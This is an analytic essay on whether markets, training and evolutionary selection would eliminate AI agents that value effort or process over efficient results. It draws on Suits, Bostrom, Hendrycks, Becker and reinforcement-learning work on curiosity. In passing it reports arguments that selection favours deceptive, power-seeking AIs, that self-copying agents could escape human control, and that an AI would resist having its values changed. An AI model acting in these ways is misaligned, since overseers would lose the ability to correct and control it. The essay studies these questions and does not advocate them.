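# Competitive selection against AI agents that deliberately take inefficient routes

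## What it means for an AI agent to value a difficult path

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as writing software, booking freight or steering a drone. Developers mostly build agents to get results, and they rank them by how good the results are and what they cost. Some writers hope for an agent that also values effort, learning or the way it does a task. Such an agent would sometimes choose a slower or more expensive route, while rivals that value only results would not. It is an open question whether it could survive selection by markets, wars and the methods that produce AI systems.

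Suppose two equally able agents, running on the same hardware, are each asked to schedule deliveries for a fleet of vans, and a published method does this well. One agent copies the method, checks it and finishes within the hour. The other knows that it could copy the method and serve the customer just as well, but it works out its own method and delivers an equally good schedule the next day. It does this because it places some value on working the method out itself, and it expects no later advantage from doing so. An agent like this is a *path-valuing agent*, which values the route to a result for the route's own sake and will give up some of the result to take it. The agent that copied the method is an *outcome-driven agent*, which ranks routes only by the results they bring and the resources they use.

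An observer who saw only the day's work could not be sure whether a path-valuing or an outcome-driven agent had done it, because an outcome-driven agent will also work out a method from scratch if that helps it reach its goal. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is a set of behaviours that help a mind figure out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it is explained. The second is the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans. The third is curiosity as something fun, which people value for its own sake. Only valuing it in this third way makes an agent path-valuing.

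Soares wrote the post to rebut the argument that a capable AI will come to love investigating because it will need to investigate things. People make the same mistake about survival. An agent sent for coffee has good reason to avoid trucks, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked, but it can work that out without fearing death. Soares does not rule out that an AI might develop something like a human drive. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky allow that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but they expect that a plain calculation of what information is worth could replace curiosity altogether.

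The writer Venkatesh Rao made nearly the same distinction in *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017). Functional thinking stops once it has served its purpose, while autotelic thinking is an end in itself and continues for as long as it is enjoyable. He tells a possibly apocryphal story about a record-breaking sprinter who explained that running was painful, so he liked to get it over with quickly. The joke depends on our assuming that great runners like to run. Rao supposes that the pleasure of thinking evolved because exploration was useful and then became independent of that function, which is one way for a drive to turn into a value. He wants someone to build an AI that thinks because it likes to, and he expects such systems to be good partners for people, though he asserts this more than he argues for it.

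### Why the preference is coherent

On the philosopher Bernard Suits's account, people who play games deliberately choose less efficient means over better ones, a preference that can otherwise look like a mistake. *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (Suits, 2014). His longer definition, first given in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), has four parts. The player aims at a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a body across a line. The player uses only permitted means. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole, or a runner who cut across the infield, would reach the intended state of affairs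 without playing the game.

Suits illustrates the point with two travellers, Smith and Jones, who are both going from A to C. The best route is through B, but Smith learns that a rule forbids it. He complies reluctantly and starts a petition to have the rule revoked. Jones refuses to sign. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there from A without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does. Smith finds this baffling, but he cannot show that Jones is making a mistake. When Jones asks why Smith is going to a concert at C, Smith can only answer that he likes concerts.

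Whether an agent values the difficult path depends on why it avoids the shortcut. If there were land mines in the infield, runners would have an ordinary reason to go round it. Like those runners, an agent that refuses to copy a published method because the licence forbids it, or because the code may hide a fault, is outcome-driven and has considered all the consequences. An agent that works from scratch because its operator told it to is in Smith's position. We can tell it from Jones by withdrawing the instruction and seeing whether it still goes the long way round.

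Jones is an imperfect model for an AI agent at work, however. *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, discusses why game-playing has value. Hurka's answer is that the goal of a game is trivial in itself, so the value lies wholly in the process. The goal of a delivery schedule, by contrast, matters to the people waiting for parcels. A path-valuing agent with a real job wants to hear the concert, like Smith, and also likes not going through B, like Jones. Suits's account shows that this preference makes sense, but not that it sacrifices little efficiency, so an agent with both aims needs some rate at which it will trade one for the other.

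Valuing a difficult path also requires a baseline, because a route is inefficient only compared with another. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell discusses the game scholar Jesper Juul's objection that one could always hold a race in which cutting across the infield is allowed. Mitchell replies that this would be a different, shorter race with its own forbidden means, such as bicycles or bear traps. Similarly, working out the method is the hard way for the scheduling agent only because a good published method exists.

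### What the preference costs

Let R(r) be the value of what an agent delivers by route r from a fixed budget of time, computing power and money. Let P(r) be the amount of the valued quality (effort, learning, craft) in that route. A path-valuing agent then chooses the route with the highest total of

R(r) + w × P(r)

where w is the weight it puts on path value. For an outcome-driven agent w is zero.

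Suppose copying yields 100 units of output from the budget and has a path value of 0, while working the method out yields 90 units and has a path value of 1. An agent that puts a weight of 5 on path value scores copying at 100 and working the method out at 95, so it copies, as an outcome-driven agent would. An agent with a weight of 20 scores them at 100 and 110, so it works the method out and gives up 10 units. The choice switches at a weight of 10, where the two routes score the same. An agent never gives up more output than its weight times the difference in path value between the two routes, because beyond that point it would prefer the efficient one. An agent with a small weight can therefore lose only a small amount of output.

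If nobody has published a method, and working one out is the most efficient way to get a schedule, then the valued route is also the efficient one. Both kinds of agent take it, and the weight doesn't make the agent less efficient, however large it is.

The *process cost* of a path-valuing agent is the share of output it loses, with equal resources, against an equally able outcome-driven agent. It equals the output of the best route minus the output of the chosen route, divided by the output of the best route, which is 10 per cent in the example. It depends on the work as much as on the agent. If the agent loses 10 per cent on one job in ten and nothing on the rest, and the jobs are of equal size, its process cost over the whole run is 1 per cent. Process cost also depends on the time horizon. If working out a method today makes the agent quicker later, the gain belongs in R, and a far-sighted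 outcome-driven agent will do the same work for that reason alone. Process cost is narrower than the alignment tax, AI researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one.

A system that makes its user do things the hard way usually does not value a difficult path for itself. A tutoring program that withholds an answer so that a student has to find it may be using the most efficient means available to produce learning, if the student came to learn. A stranger case would be a program that made an accountant add up columns by hand because it approved of hard work in general. It would value a difficult path for somebody else. The accountant would lose time, and a measure of the agent's own output could miss that loss.

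The other sort is the model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train models to do this because it improves the answers. If a shorter chain worked as well, an outcome-driven agent would use it, in the way Rao describes functional thinking. Some models keep reasoning after it stops helping, but that may only be a failure to judge when to stop, not a sign that they value reasoning. The distinction matters for describing what an agent values, but much less to a buyer who sees only a price and a result and will drop a wasteful agent and a path-valuing one for the same reason.

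### How competition selects among agents

Competition removes or spreads a trait only under three conditions. First, agents must differ in how much of the trait they have. If every developer built path-valuing agents with the same weight, competition would have nothing to select between. Second, some agents must succeed more than others, partly because of the trait. If process cost were zero, and nobody cared about the difference for other reasons, path-valuing agents would do no worse than the rest. Third, successful designs must be copied, or kept while others are dropped. If each new generation of agents were designed independently of the last, a bad year for path-valuing agents would have no lasting effect.

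*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies this reasoning to minds that run on computers. Bostrom uses "reproductive success" broadly, to cover the duplication of a digital mind and the spread of a form of organisation as well as biological offspring. Copying is the condition that software meets most easily. Bostrom notes that artificial intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, with no period of growing up, and suggests that their population might double in days or less. Variation does not need to be large at the start, because on his assumptions the types that maximise their own spread win out even when they begin as a minority.

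For AI agents, several different processes do the selecting, and they do not all see the same thing.

Selection begins in training, where reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. A comment under *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a network learns a capability if and only if it raises reward in its environment, so agents that can solve an environment without exploring will not learn to explore. On this view, a taste for hard routes must raise reward before the agent is released. The argument is stronger for capabilities than for values, since a value that never changes the agent's choices during training does not lower its reward, and so training does not select against it.

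*Developers* decide which trained models to release, build on or abandon. *Buyers* choose among the released agents on price, speed and quality, and sometimes on how the agent does the work, just as some people pay more for a handmade chair. *Armed forces* select through procurement and then through combat, which can destroy the slower side and its designs. Selection through *growth by reinvestment* can happen without anyone choosing. If agents, or the firms that run them, put their earnings into more computing power and more copies, those that lose less output to inefficiency become more numerous.

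These processes can favor different behavior. A developer might reward exploration in training because it produces a more capable model, then find that customers resent paying for the exploration. Selection also works on groups of agents. Bostrom argues that a state that shelters less productive ways of life within its borders still faces competitive pressure from states that do not.

Losing could mean two things for path-valuing agents. Bostrom imagines people who have moved their minds onto computers and can buy almost any mental skill as a service. Some still do tasks themselves that others could do more efficiently, much as some people knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient minds to outcompete these hobbyists over time. He says this could mean that the efficient minds gradually acquire the hobbyists' resources until the hobbyists have nothing left and die out. It could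 also mean that the hobbyists carry on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

If valuing a difficult path reduces a group's output by a tenth, its share of total resources will shrink. Suppose a path-valuing group and an outcome-driven group start with equal resources, reinvest everything, and grow in proportion to their output. By the time the outcome-driven group has doubled its resources ten times, the path-valuing group has doubled its own nine times. The path-valuing group is then 512 times as rich as when it started, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. It would go extinct only if the richer group took what it holds or outbid it for something it cannot do without. Bostrom doubts that the hobbyists could hold off such rivals forever, though he grants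 that strict enforcement of property rights might protect what they already own. He would count even their survival on those terms as a disaster, because the resources that went to the others could have supported lives like theirs.

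## The case that competition removes agents that spend resources on process

In Bostrom's story about the hobbyists, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, the skills for sale are modules taken from minds that have been moved onto computers, such as the part that does arithmetic. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, which pushes everyone towards using them. A competitive mind keeps outsourcing until it has handed over its language and even the decisions about its own life. The hobbyist who does her own sums ends up with the same accounts and less time. An AI agent that insists on working out its own delivery schedule likewise uses more time without getting a better result.

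Bostrom allows that outsourcing might be inefficient. If a maths module works well only with a language module tailored to fit it, the most efficient unit may be a whole mind of roughly human size. Economists ask a similar question about firms, which do some work in-house because arranging for somebody else to do it would cost more. But Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that whole minds will be the most efficient unit.

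In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay whole and conscious but give up whatever they did for enjoyment, including games, art, sport and scientific discovery. He imagines that the fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This is closer to the case of a path-valuing agent, which could keep all its abilities and still lose the competition because it likes using them.

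Bostrom thinks the survival of people who spend a great deal of time on hobbies is weak evidence that inefficient agents would survive competition, because human tastes have not caught up with present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Evolution corrects such tastes slowly because a couple can have only about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. Software that copies itself in minutes would remove this delay. Bostrom also doubts that play would survive as a costly signal of quality, since an auditor could check the quality with fewer resources. He does not predict either scenario, and says we have no strong reason to think that evolution will or won't go this way.

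Efficient minds could win even if they started as a small minority, and that minority would appear even if minds copied themselves perfectly, without mutations. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would happily move onto computers, copy themselves many times and give up leisure. Other efficient minds would arise later as minds learned, enhanced themselves or recombined their modules in unforeseen ways. Most developers are already trying to build outcome-driven AI agents, so these designs do not start as a minority.

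### How a value can disappear while its owners survive

Competition can also remove a trait without removing the agents that had it. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes rats that arrive on an empty island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out.

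Alexander, a blogger, calls this a multipolar trap. One rival finds that it can get more of what they are all competing for by sacrificing something else it values, and the others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. A developer whose path-valuing agent is losing customers can save the business by retraining the agent to care less about process, which means lowering the weight w introduced earlier. The product line survives, and the agent may keep most of what it knew.

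Alexander names four things that can limit such races. Resources may be plentiful, physical limits may stop rivals from sacrificing any more, winning may depend on satisfying people, or the rivals may coordinate. A coffee plantation cannot let quality slip too far, because its customers would notice, but it can use a toxic pesticide that they do not know about. A buyer who likes careful work protects an AI agent in a similar way, but only while the buyer can see the work and is still the one paying. Alexander expects technology to make resources scarce again, remove the physical limits and make satisfying people less necessary for winning. Technology could also help rivals coordinate, but he doubts they will do so nearly well enough, partly because people are building markets that nobody can trace or stop.

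Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook would be much better if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This is a good answer for problems like pollution, where everyone would gain if each held back a little. It is weaker for a path-valuing agent, which spends extra resources on process whether or not its rivals are kind, unless those rivals are kind enough to leave it some of the market.

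Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for selection given earlier: variation, inheritance and differences in success. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises his case that AI already meets all three. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-3 descended from GPT-2, and the companies with the best systems pull ahead of the rest. Hendrycks expects corporations and governments to adopt the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to deceive, seek power and observe only weak moral constraints.

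The point about constraints also applies to process. An agent that will do a job in only some of the possible ways has fewer options than one that will do it in any way, and sometimes the best option will be one it has ruled out. Hendrycks also cites developers' move from symbolic programs, whose rules people could read and check, to deep learning systems, which perform better but are much harder to understand. The developers gave up a way of working that many of them valued. But deep learning could do things that symbolic programs could not, so the example shows that developers will give up a valued method for a very large gain, not that they would do so for a tenth more output.

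His conclusion that selection favours selfishness is also stronger than the case against path-valuing agents requires. Selection would remove these agents even if it only favoured results that are better or use fewer resources.

### The arithmetic of a growth gap

Suppose path-valuing and outcome-driven agents each start with half of all resources. The outcome-driven group grows at 50 per cent a year and the path-valuing group at 45 per cent. These are continuous rates, as if a bank added interest at every moment instead of once a year. If g is the gap between the two rates, here 0.05, then after t years the path-valuing group's share of the total is

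1 / (1 + e^(g × t))

The slower group's share falls to a tenth when the faster group is nine times as large. If the groups start equal in size, this takes ln 9 / g years, where g is the gap between their annual growth rates. With a gap of 5 percentage points, it takes about 44 years. With a gap of 100 percentage points, it takes about 2.2 years.

| Gap in growth rates | Path-valuing share falls from a half to a tenth | Path-valuing share falls from a half to a hundredth | Outcome-driven share rises from one in a million to a half |
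|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 44 years | 92 years | 276 years |
| 100 points a year | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 14 years |

The last column shows why Bostrom need not worry about how few efficient minds there are at first. Making the minority ten times smaller adds the same delay each time, 46 years with the narrow gap and 2.3 years with the wide one.

The gap in annual growth rates can widen to 100 percentage points without the path-valuing agent becoming more wasteful. If spending a tenth of its resources on process lowers its growth from 50 to 45 per cent, the same fraction lowers growth from 1,000 to 900 per cent, so it doubles every 28 days instead of every 25. In both cases, path-valuing agents' share falls to a tenth after the faster group has doubled about 32 times. Those doublings take less time at higher growth rates, and Bostrom thinks digital minds might double in days.

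A small loss of output to process can also produce a large gap in growth. So far growth has been proportional to output, but an agent can reinvest only what is left after paying for computing power and other running costs. If those costs are 80, an outcome-driven agent that produces 100 has 20 to reinvest, while a path-valuing agent that produces 90 has 10. Losing a tenth of its output has therefore halved its growth. If the two agents grow at 50 and 25 per cent a year, the path-valuing agent's share falls to a tenth in under nine years. When margins are thinner, the same loss of output reduces growth by a larger proportion.

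The calculation assumes that the gap stays constant. A path-valuing agent that stopped taking inefficient routes whenever it fell behind would close the gap, and one that became faster through practice might reverse it. The calculation also assumes that both groups reinvest everything. If the owners of the outcome-driven agents spend their profits on luxuries, the advantage shrinks. Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody protects the slower group with taxes, subsidies or reserved markets, the kind of remedies Bostrom wants a single world authority to provide.

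Path-valuing agents could also survive steady selection against them if developers kept converting outcome-driven agents into path-valuing ones. With a gap of 5 points, converting 1% of the outcome-driven agents each year, measured by resources, would make the path-valuing share settle at a fifth instead of falling towards zero.

The calculation also assumes that growth has no limit. The path-valuing group's share takes 44 years to fall to a tenth, and by then the group would be almost 400 million times as rich as when it began. No economy could grow like that for long. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time, while copying is exponential. Once total resources stop growing, a group whose share falls from a half to a tenth loses four-fifths of what it owned. If copying then drives incomes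 down to the cost of staying in operation, an agent that produces 90 and needs 95 to keep running cannot survive, so the group would die out rather than just shrink.

### What markets select for

Economists have long asked whether markets remove firms that do not maximise profit. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that motives hardly matter. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer can predict which road will still have traffic without assuming that any driver chose well. On this account, a market could remove path-valuing agents even if no buyer objected to their values or knew about them.

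But in Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, even if it could have made a larger one. A path-valuing agent can therefore survive as long as it covers its costs. How much it can waste depends on how efficient its rivals are and how far they have pushed down prices. Alchian gives no figure for this because he offered an argument without a formal model.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) gives a more exact account of what a taste costs. Becker considered employers who dislike hiring members of some group and behave as if those workers' wages were higher than they are. These employers turn away workers who would have earned them money, so the taste reduces their profit. The same accounting applies to a more benign taste, such as one for craft. An employer without the taste has lower costs and, if it can expand without its unit costs rising, can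 cut prices and eventually supply the whole market. A firm that gets 90 units from inputs that yield a rival 100 has unit costs 11 per cent higher, so it loses money on every sale once the price has fallen to the rival's unit cost.

Becker's employers can stay in business if their efficient rivals cannot expand, perhaps because good managers are scarce or the law protects a monopoly. An owner can also accept a lower income to run the business as he likes. He will then turn down a more efficient buyer's offer unless it makes up for the lost enjoyment as well as the lost earnings. An AI agent is usually in a weaker position than this owner, because the company that owns it bears the cost of the agent's taste and gets no enjoyment in return.

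Customers' tastes are more durable in Becker's analysis because firms are paid to cater to them. If buyers will pay extra for an agent that works things out for itself, the market rewards the trait instead of removing it.

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which traders end up with the wealth in a financial market. Each trader in their model saves a fixed share of wealth and follows a rule for investing it. Among traders who save at the same rate, wealth shifts towards the one whose rule gives the highest average growth in the logarithm of wealth. A rational trader whose attitude to risk leads them away from that rule can lose to a trader with mistaken beliefs who happens to invest closer to it. If two traders invest in the same way but one saves less, that trader's share of wealth shrinks towards zero.

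Their later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), lets traders plan their saving. Blume and Easley assume that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, and that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. Survival then depends on patience and accuracy, and attitudes to risk drop out. Each trader gets a score:

ln(discount factor) − (distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth)

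The discount factor is how much a trader values consumption next year compared with this year. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure that is zero when a trader's beliefs are right. A trader's share of consumption shrinks toward zero if anyone else has a higher score.

Suppose the economy depends on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One trader has a discount factor of 0.95 but thinks heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. Another has a discount factor of 0.94 and knows the coin is fair. The patient trader scores about −0.072 and the accurate one about −0.062, so the accurate trader survives even though she spends more freely. An agent that uses up resources on a process it enjoys resembles the impatient trader. If its rivals are equally accurate, it eventually loses even if its taste for the process is slight, though in that case losing takes a very long time. If its way of working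 gives it better beliefs, it can use up somewhat more resources than its rivals and still survive. Blume and Easley also found that these results can fail when some risks cannot be traded, and traders with poor beliefs then sometimes survive.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) poses a bigger problem for the idea that only profit maximisers last. In its model, a firm has uncertain earnings and a cash reserve, and it fails when the reserve runs out. The owner wants the largest expected stream of withdrawals, valuing money today above money later, and achieves this by withdrawing everything above a certain level. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually empty it, so the profit-maximising firm is certain to fail. A firm that keeps more of its earnings can have a positive chance of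 lasting for ever. If enough such firms enter the market, then after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profit.

As a rough calculation, suppose a firm expects to earn £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and holds £6 million in reserve. If it never pays anything out, the usual formula for a random walk with an upward drift gives it about a 5 per cent chance of ever going bust. If it values process and spends a tenth of its expected earnings on it, the chance rises to 6.7 per cent. A profit maximiser that hands every surplus to its owner is certain to fail eventually. The path-valuing firm is much safer than the profit maximiser, but only because it keeps the rest of its money. An equally cautious firm that spends nothing on process would be safer still, and a firm that valued only growth, a kind of agent that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith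 has discussed, would be the safest of all.

The calculation leaves out price competition, which is what harms inefficient firms in Becker's model. If efficient firms can expand and bring prices down, the path-valuing firm's expected earnings keep falling, and once they turn negative, no reserve is large enough to save it. If efficient firms cannot expand, the path-valuing firm may survive indefinitely.

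### Breeding and natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to Hendrycks's use of evolution. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that farm animals and pets meet them too. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, and breeders have made most of them gentle by usually keeping aggressive dogs from breeding. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, and that when people choose which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

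Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control over reproduction. They classify AI as domesticated because people decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Companies also borrow ideas from each other's products, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large planned changes, whereas evolution mostly makes small ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds the same division in a later paper by AI researchers, which separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

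Experiments with self-copying programs show what can happen when nobody sets the criteria for selection. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a digital world with no hand-written goals, where parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. In another system, AVIDA, the experimenters rewarded programs for carrying out logic tasks, and complexity increased, although conflict also appeared. These organisms were very simple, but the parasites dropped a resource-intensive procedure as soon as they could get its product elsewhere.

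The breeding objection answers Hendrycks better than it defends path-valuing agents. A breeder doesn't want a dog that bites her, and a company doesn't want an AI agent that works against it, but both also want productivity. A farmer may be fond of a cow that gives little milk, but if neighbouring farms replace such cows and the price of milk falls, keeping it costs her more every year. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply and take over. They use this to argue that useful systems will crowd out selfish ones. The same process would crowd out an agent that delivers a day late because it chose to work out its own method.

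Boudry and Friederich consider competition between breeders, mainly through the example of aviation, which became safer while airlines fought for customers because passengers cared about safety. But safe arrival is a result, and the comparison would help the case for a path-valuing agent only if passengers also wanted the plane to take a longer route. Their other example, nuclear power, comes closer to a trait that reduces output. Regulators and a frightened public made it very safe, and Boudry complains that the rules now make reactors costly and slow to build. The trait survived, but the industry built less than it might have. Boudry also mentions language models so cautious that users complain they are boring, and buyers might react similarly to other traits they find tiresome.

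Under human control, the fate of path-valuing agents depends on competition between breeders who would give up some yield for the trait and breeders who would not, much like the competition between Becker's employers. The trait can last where breeders have money to spare or customers share their taste. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, human tastes would no longer affect which agents survive. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

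It should be possible to tell the two accounts apart by watching what developers do with a trait that they say they want but that reduces productivity by a known amount. Suppose several developers offer a path-valuing version of an agent beside a plain one that is 10 per cent more productive. If human preference governs selection, the path-valuing versions should last as long as developers and buyers want them, however crowded the market. If competition for yield governs it, those versions should disappear first where margins are thinnest and the process uses the most resources, even though developers and buyers say they want the same things as before. Sales figures alone would not be enough, since buyers may have changed their minds. An investigator would have to ask developers and buyers before each release what they want, and then check whether the developers who dropped the trait had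 stopped wanting it or could no longer afford it.

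## Whether a drive to learn is a handicap or an advantage

The argument that competition removes path-valuing agents depends on their preferences lowering their output. A drive to learn may not do that, because learning often increases output later. But outcome-driven agents also learn when they expect it to increase their output. A drive to learn is therefore an advantage only if it leads an agent to better decisions about what to learn than it would make by estimating the benefit.

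### Calculating what information is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable mind to estimate the payoff of learning something. This payoff, the *value of information*, is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns the answer to a question before it decides, and it is zero if no possible answer would change the decision. To calculate it, the agent finds the best action for each possible answer, averages the expected results according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the result it expects from acting immediately.

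In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculation like this can allow for surprises. They consider somebody who digs up an odd patch of dirt just to find out what is there, and discovers treasure that the calculation seems bound to miss. A mind could look back over such cases, notice that checking odd things is sometimes useful, and turn that into a policy without enjoying any of it. It might investigate every strange noise, but strange dirt only when digging takes little effort, and revise the policy as results came in.

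They also think that human curiosity is poorly suited to the modern world. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. The real explanation is far more useful, but the mathematics often bores students. Evolution has not had time to make us enjoy the most valuable kinds of learning, and it left us open to distractions such as pointless puzzle games.

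Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a calculation could replace the drive to learn, but they limit this prediction in a footnote. They expect AIs to make their search for information more efficient "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". A path-valuing agent has a preference of this kind, so the prediction does not cover it.

Their own reasoning about goals explains why such an agent would keep its preference. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and argue that it would not redesign itself to feel happiness because it can foresee that it would then spend some of its resources on being happy and make fewer cubes. An agent that loves investigating would judge a plan to remove that love in the same way, accepting only if the extra output were worth more to it than the investigating it gave up. An agent that had a curiosity drive but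 did not care about having it would accept much more readily. Becoming smarter would not by itself lead an agent to discard a value it endorses, so developers, buyers or rivals would have to remove it.

### Why a trained network may not need to play

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* supplied the earlier argument about training, thinks animals play because of a biological limit. A kitten has to practice pouncing on pretend prey because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, and its genes cannot carry everything the adult has learned. A newborn kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent adult. The makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into each new body, and the network would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to legs that move a little differently.

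Robots can also pool their experience, which lets a population explore even if none of its members is curious. Each robot could commit to one theory of how the world works and act on it until it succeeded or broke. The owners would then update the shared network with the results. Gwern describes these robots as closed-minded fanatics, and notes that dividing the theories among them can be an optimal way for the population to explore.

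On his account, curiosity is an advantage only if the surroundings are new enough to be worth studying but regular enough to learn from, and the agent can act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to make up for the effort of learning. Plants are never curious because they cannot act on what they might learn.

Gwern's argument is strong against an agent that insists on rediscovering what its owner already has on file, but weaker against exploration in general, because somebody has to make a discovery before anyone can copy it. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and lets one of them spend half its time exploring, it loses 0.005 per cent of its output, and one good find can improve all the copies. If every copy spent half its time exploring the same things, the company would lose half its output and learn little more. Copying also helps less when the knowledge is local,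 such as how one customer's undocumented accounting system behaves.

Another commenter on the same post asks how a mind becomes capable enough to decide when to investigate. A superintelligence can choose to investigate because it knows that doing so is useful, but a network at the start of training doesn't know this. The commenter expects developers to build in curiosity drives by default, because they supplement a sparse reward signal and let an agent improve by playing on its own. A curiosity drive could therefore be useful while an agent is learning but become wasteful afterward.

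### How a bonus corrects a bad estimate

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains why a limited agent might benefit from a drive to learn. An ideal learner would treat its own knowledge as part of its situation and plan ahead, considering everything it might discover, but the usual reinforcement learning algorithms don't directly account for the value of information.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward, or spend energy crawling to a nearby bush, which has better food one time in ten. If the bush is empty, it can crawl back and never look again. The trip is worth making only if the caterpillar cares enough about its later meals, so a perfectly rational one might never find the better food. This calculation is easy with two plants, but the number of possible discoveries soon becomes too large for any practical agent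 to consider. Such agents misjudge the value of information, and a bonus for gathering it can make their estimates more accurate.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 10 or a gamble that is equally likely to pay 20 or nothing. Each is worth 10 on average. The agent can first buy a test that shows how the gamble would turn out. Half the time, the test will show that the gamble would pay 20, and the agent will gamble. Otherwise it will take the sure 10. The agent then receives 15 on average instead of 10, so the test is worth 5.

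Now suppose the agent wrongly puts the chance of a 20 at 20 per cent. It expects the test to yield 20 a fifth of the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 12, so it will pay at most 2 for the test. If the test costs 4, the agent turns it down and misses an expected gain of 1. A curiosity bonus of 3 for running the test raises its valuation to 5, which is correct even though its beliefs are still wrong. With the same bonus, an agent that knew the odds would value the test at 8 and could overpay by up to 3.

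The table shows how the effect changes as the agent's beliefs improve. The figures are based on a test price that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The last column gives the average change in real earnings for each choice the agent faces.

| Agent's estimate of the chance of a 20 | Value it puts on the test | Value with a bonus of 3 | Effect of the bonus on real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
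| 20% | 2 | 5 | +0.45 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | +0.15 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 7 | −0.15 |
| 50% (correct) | 5 | 8 | −0.45 |

The bonus helps only while the agent undervalues the test by more than half the bonus, so it becomes a handicap well before the agent is perfectly informed. A designer could avoid the loss by shrinking the bonus as the agent learned, but an agent that valued testing for its own sake would not want the bonus to shrink.

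A bonus can also reward the wrong behavior. Researchers often reward an agent for observations it failed to predict. An agent with this bonus may stop in front of a television that changes channels at random, because every picture surprises it, even though none is useful. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the opposite bonus, for avoiding surprise, can leave an agent staring at a blank wall.

### Early experiments with drives

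*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, 2010) tested whether selecting agents for results would favour a drive that did not itself produce results. A simple learning agent lived in a six-by-six grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food immediately, before it escaped. The agent's fitness depended only on eating. In one version, it lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000.

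The researchers then searched through many reward functions for the one that produced the fittest agents. The best one rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating, although opening boxes didn't increase their fitness in the first half of life. These agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise, and did worse.

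This is a clear case in which selecting agents for their results produced agents that like an activity. It depended on the agents being unable to work out that food might appear later. As Lidayan and colleagues note, Singh and his co-workers concluded that the best reward depends on both the agent's abilities and what the environments have in common.

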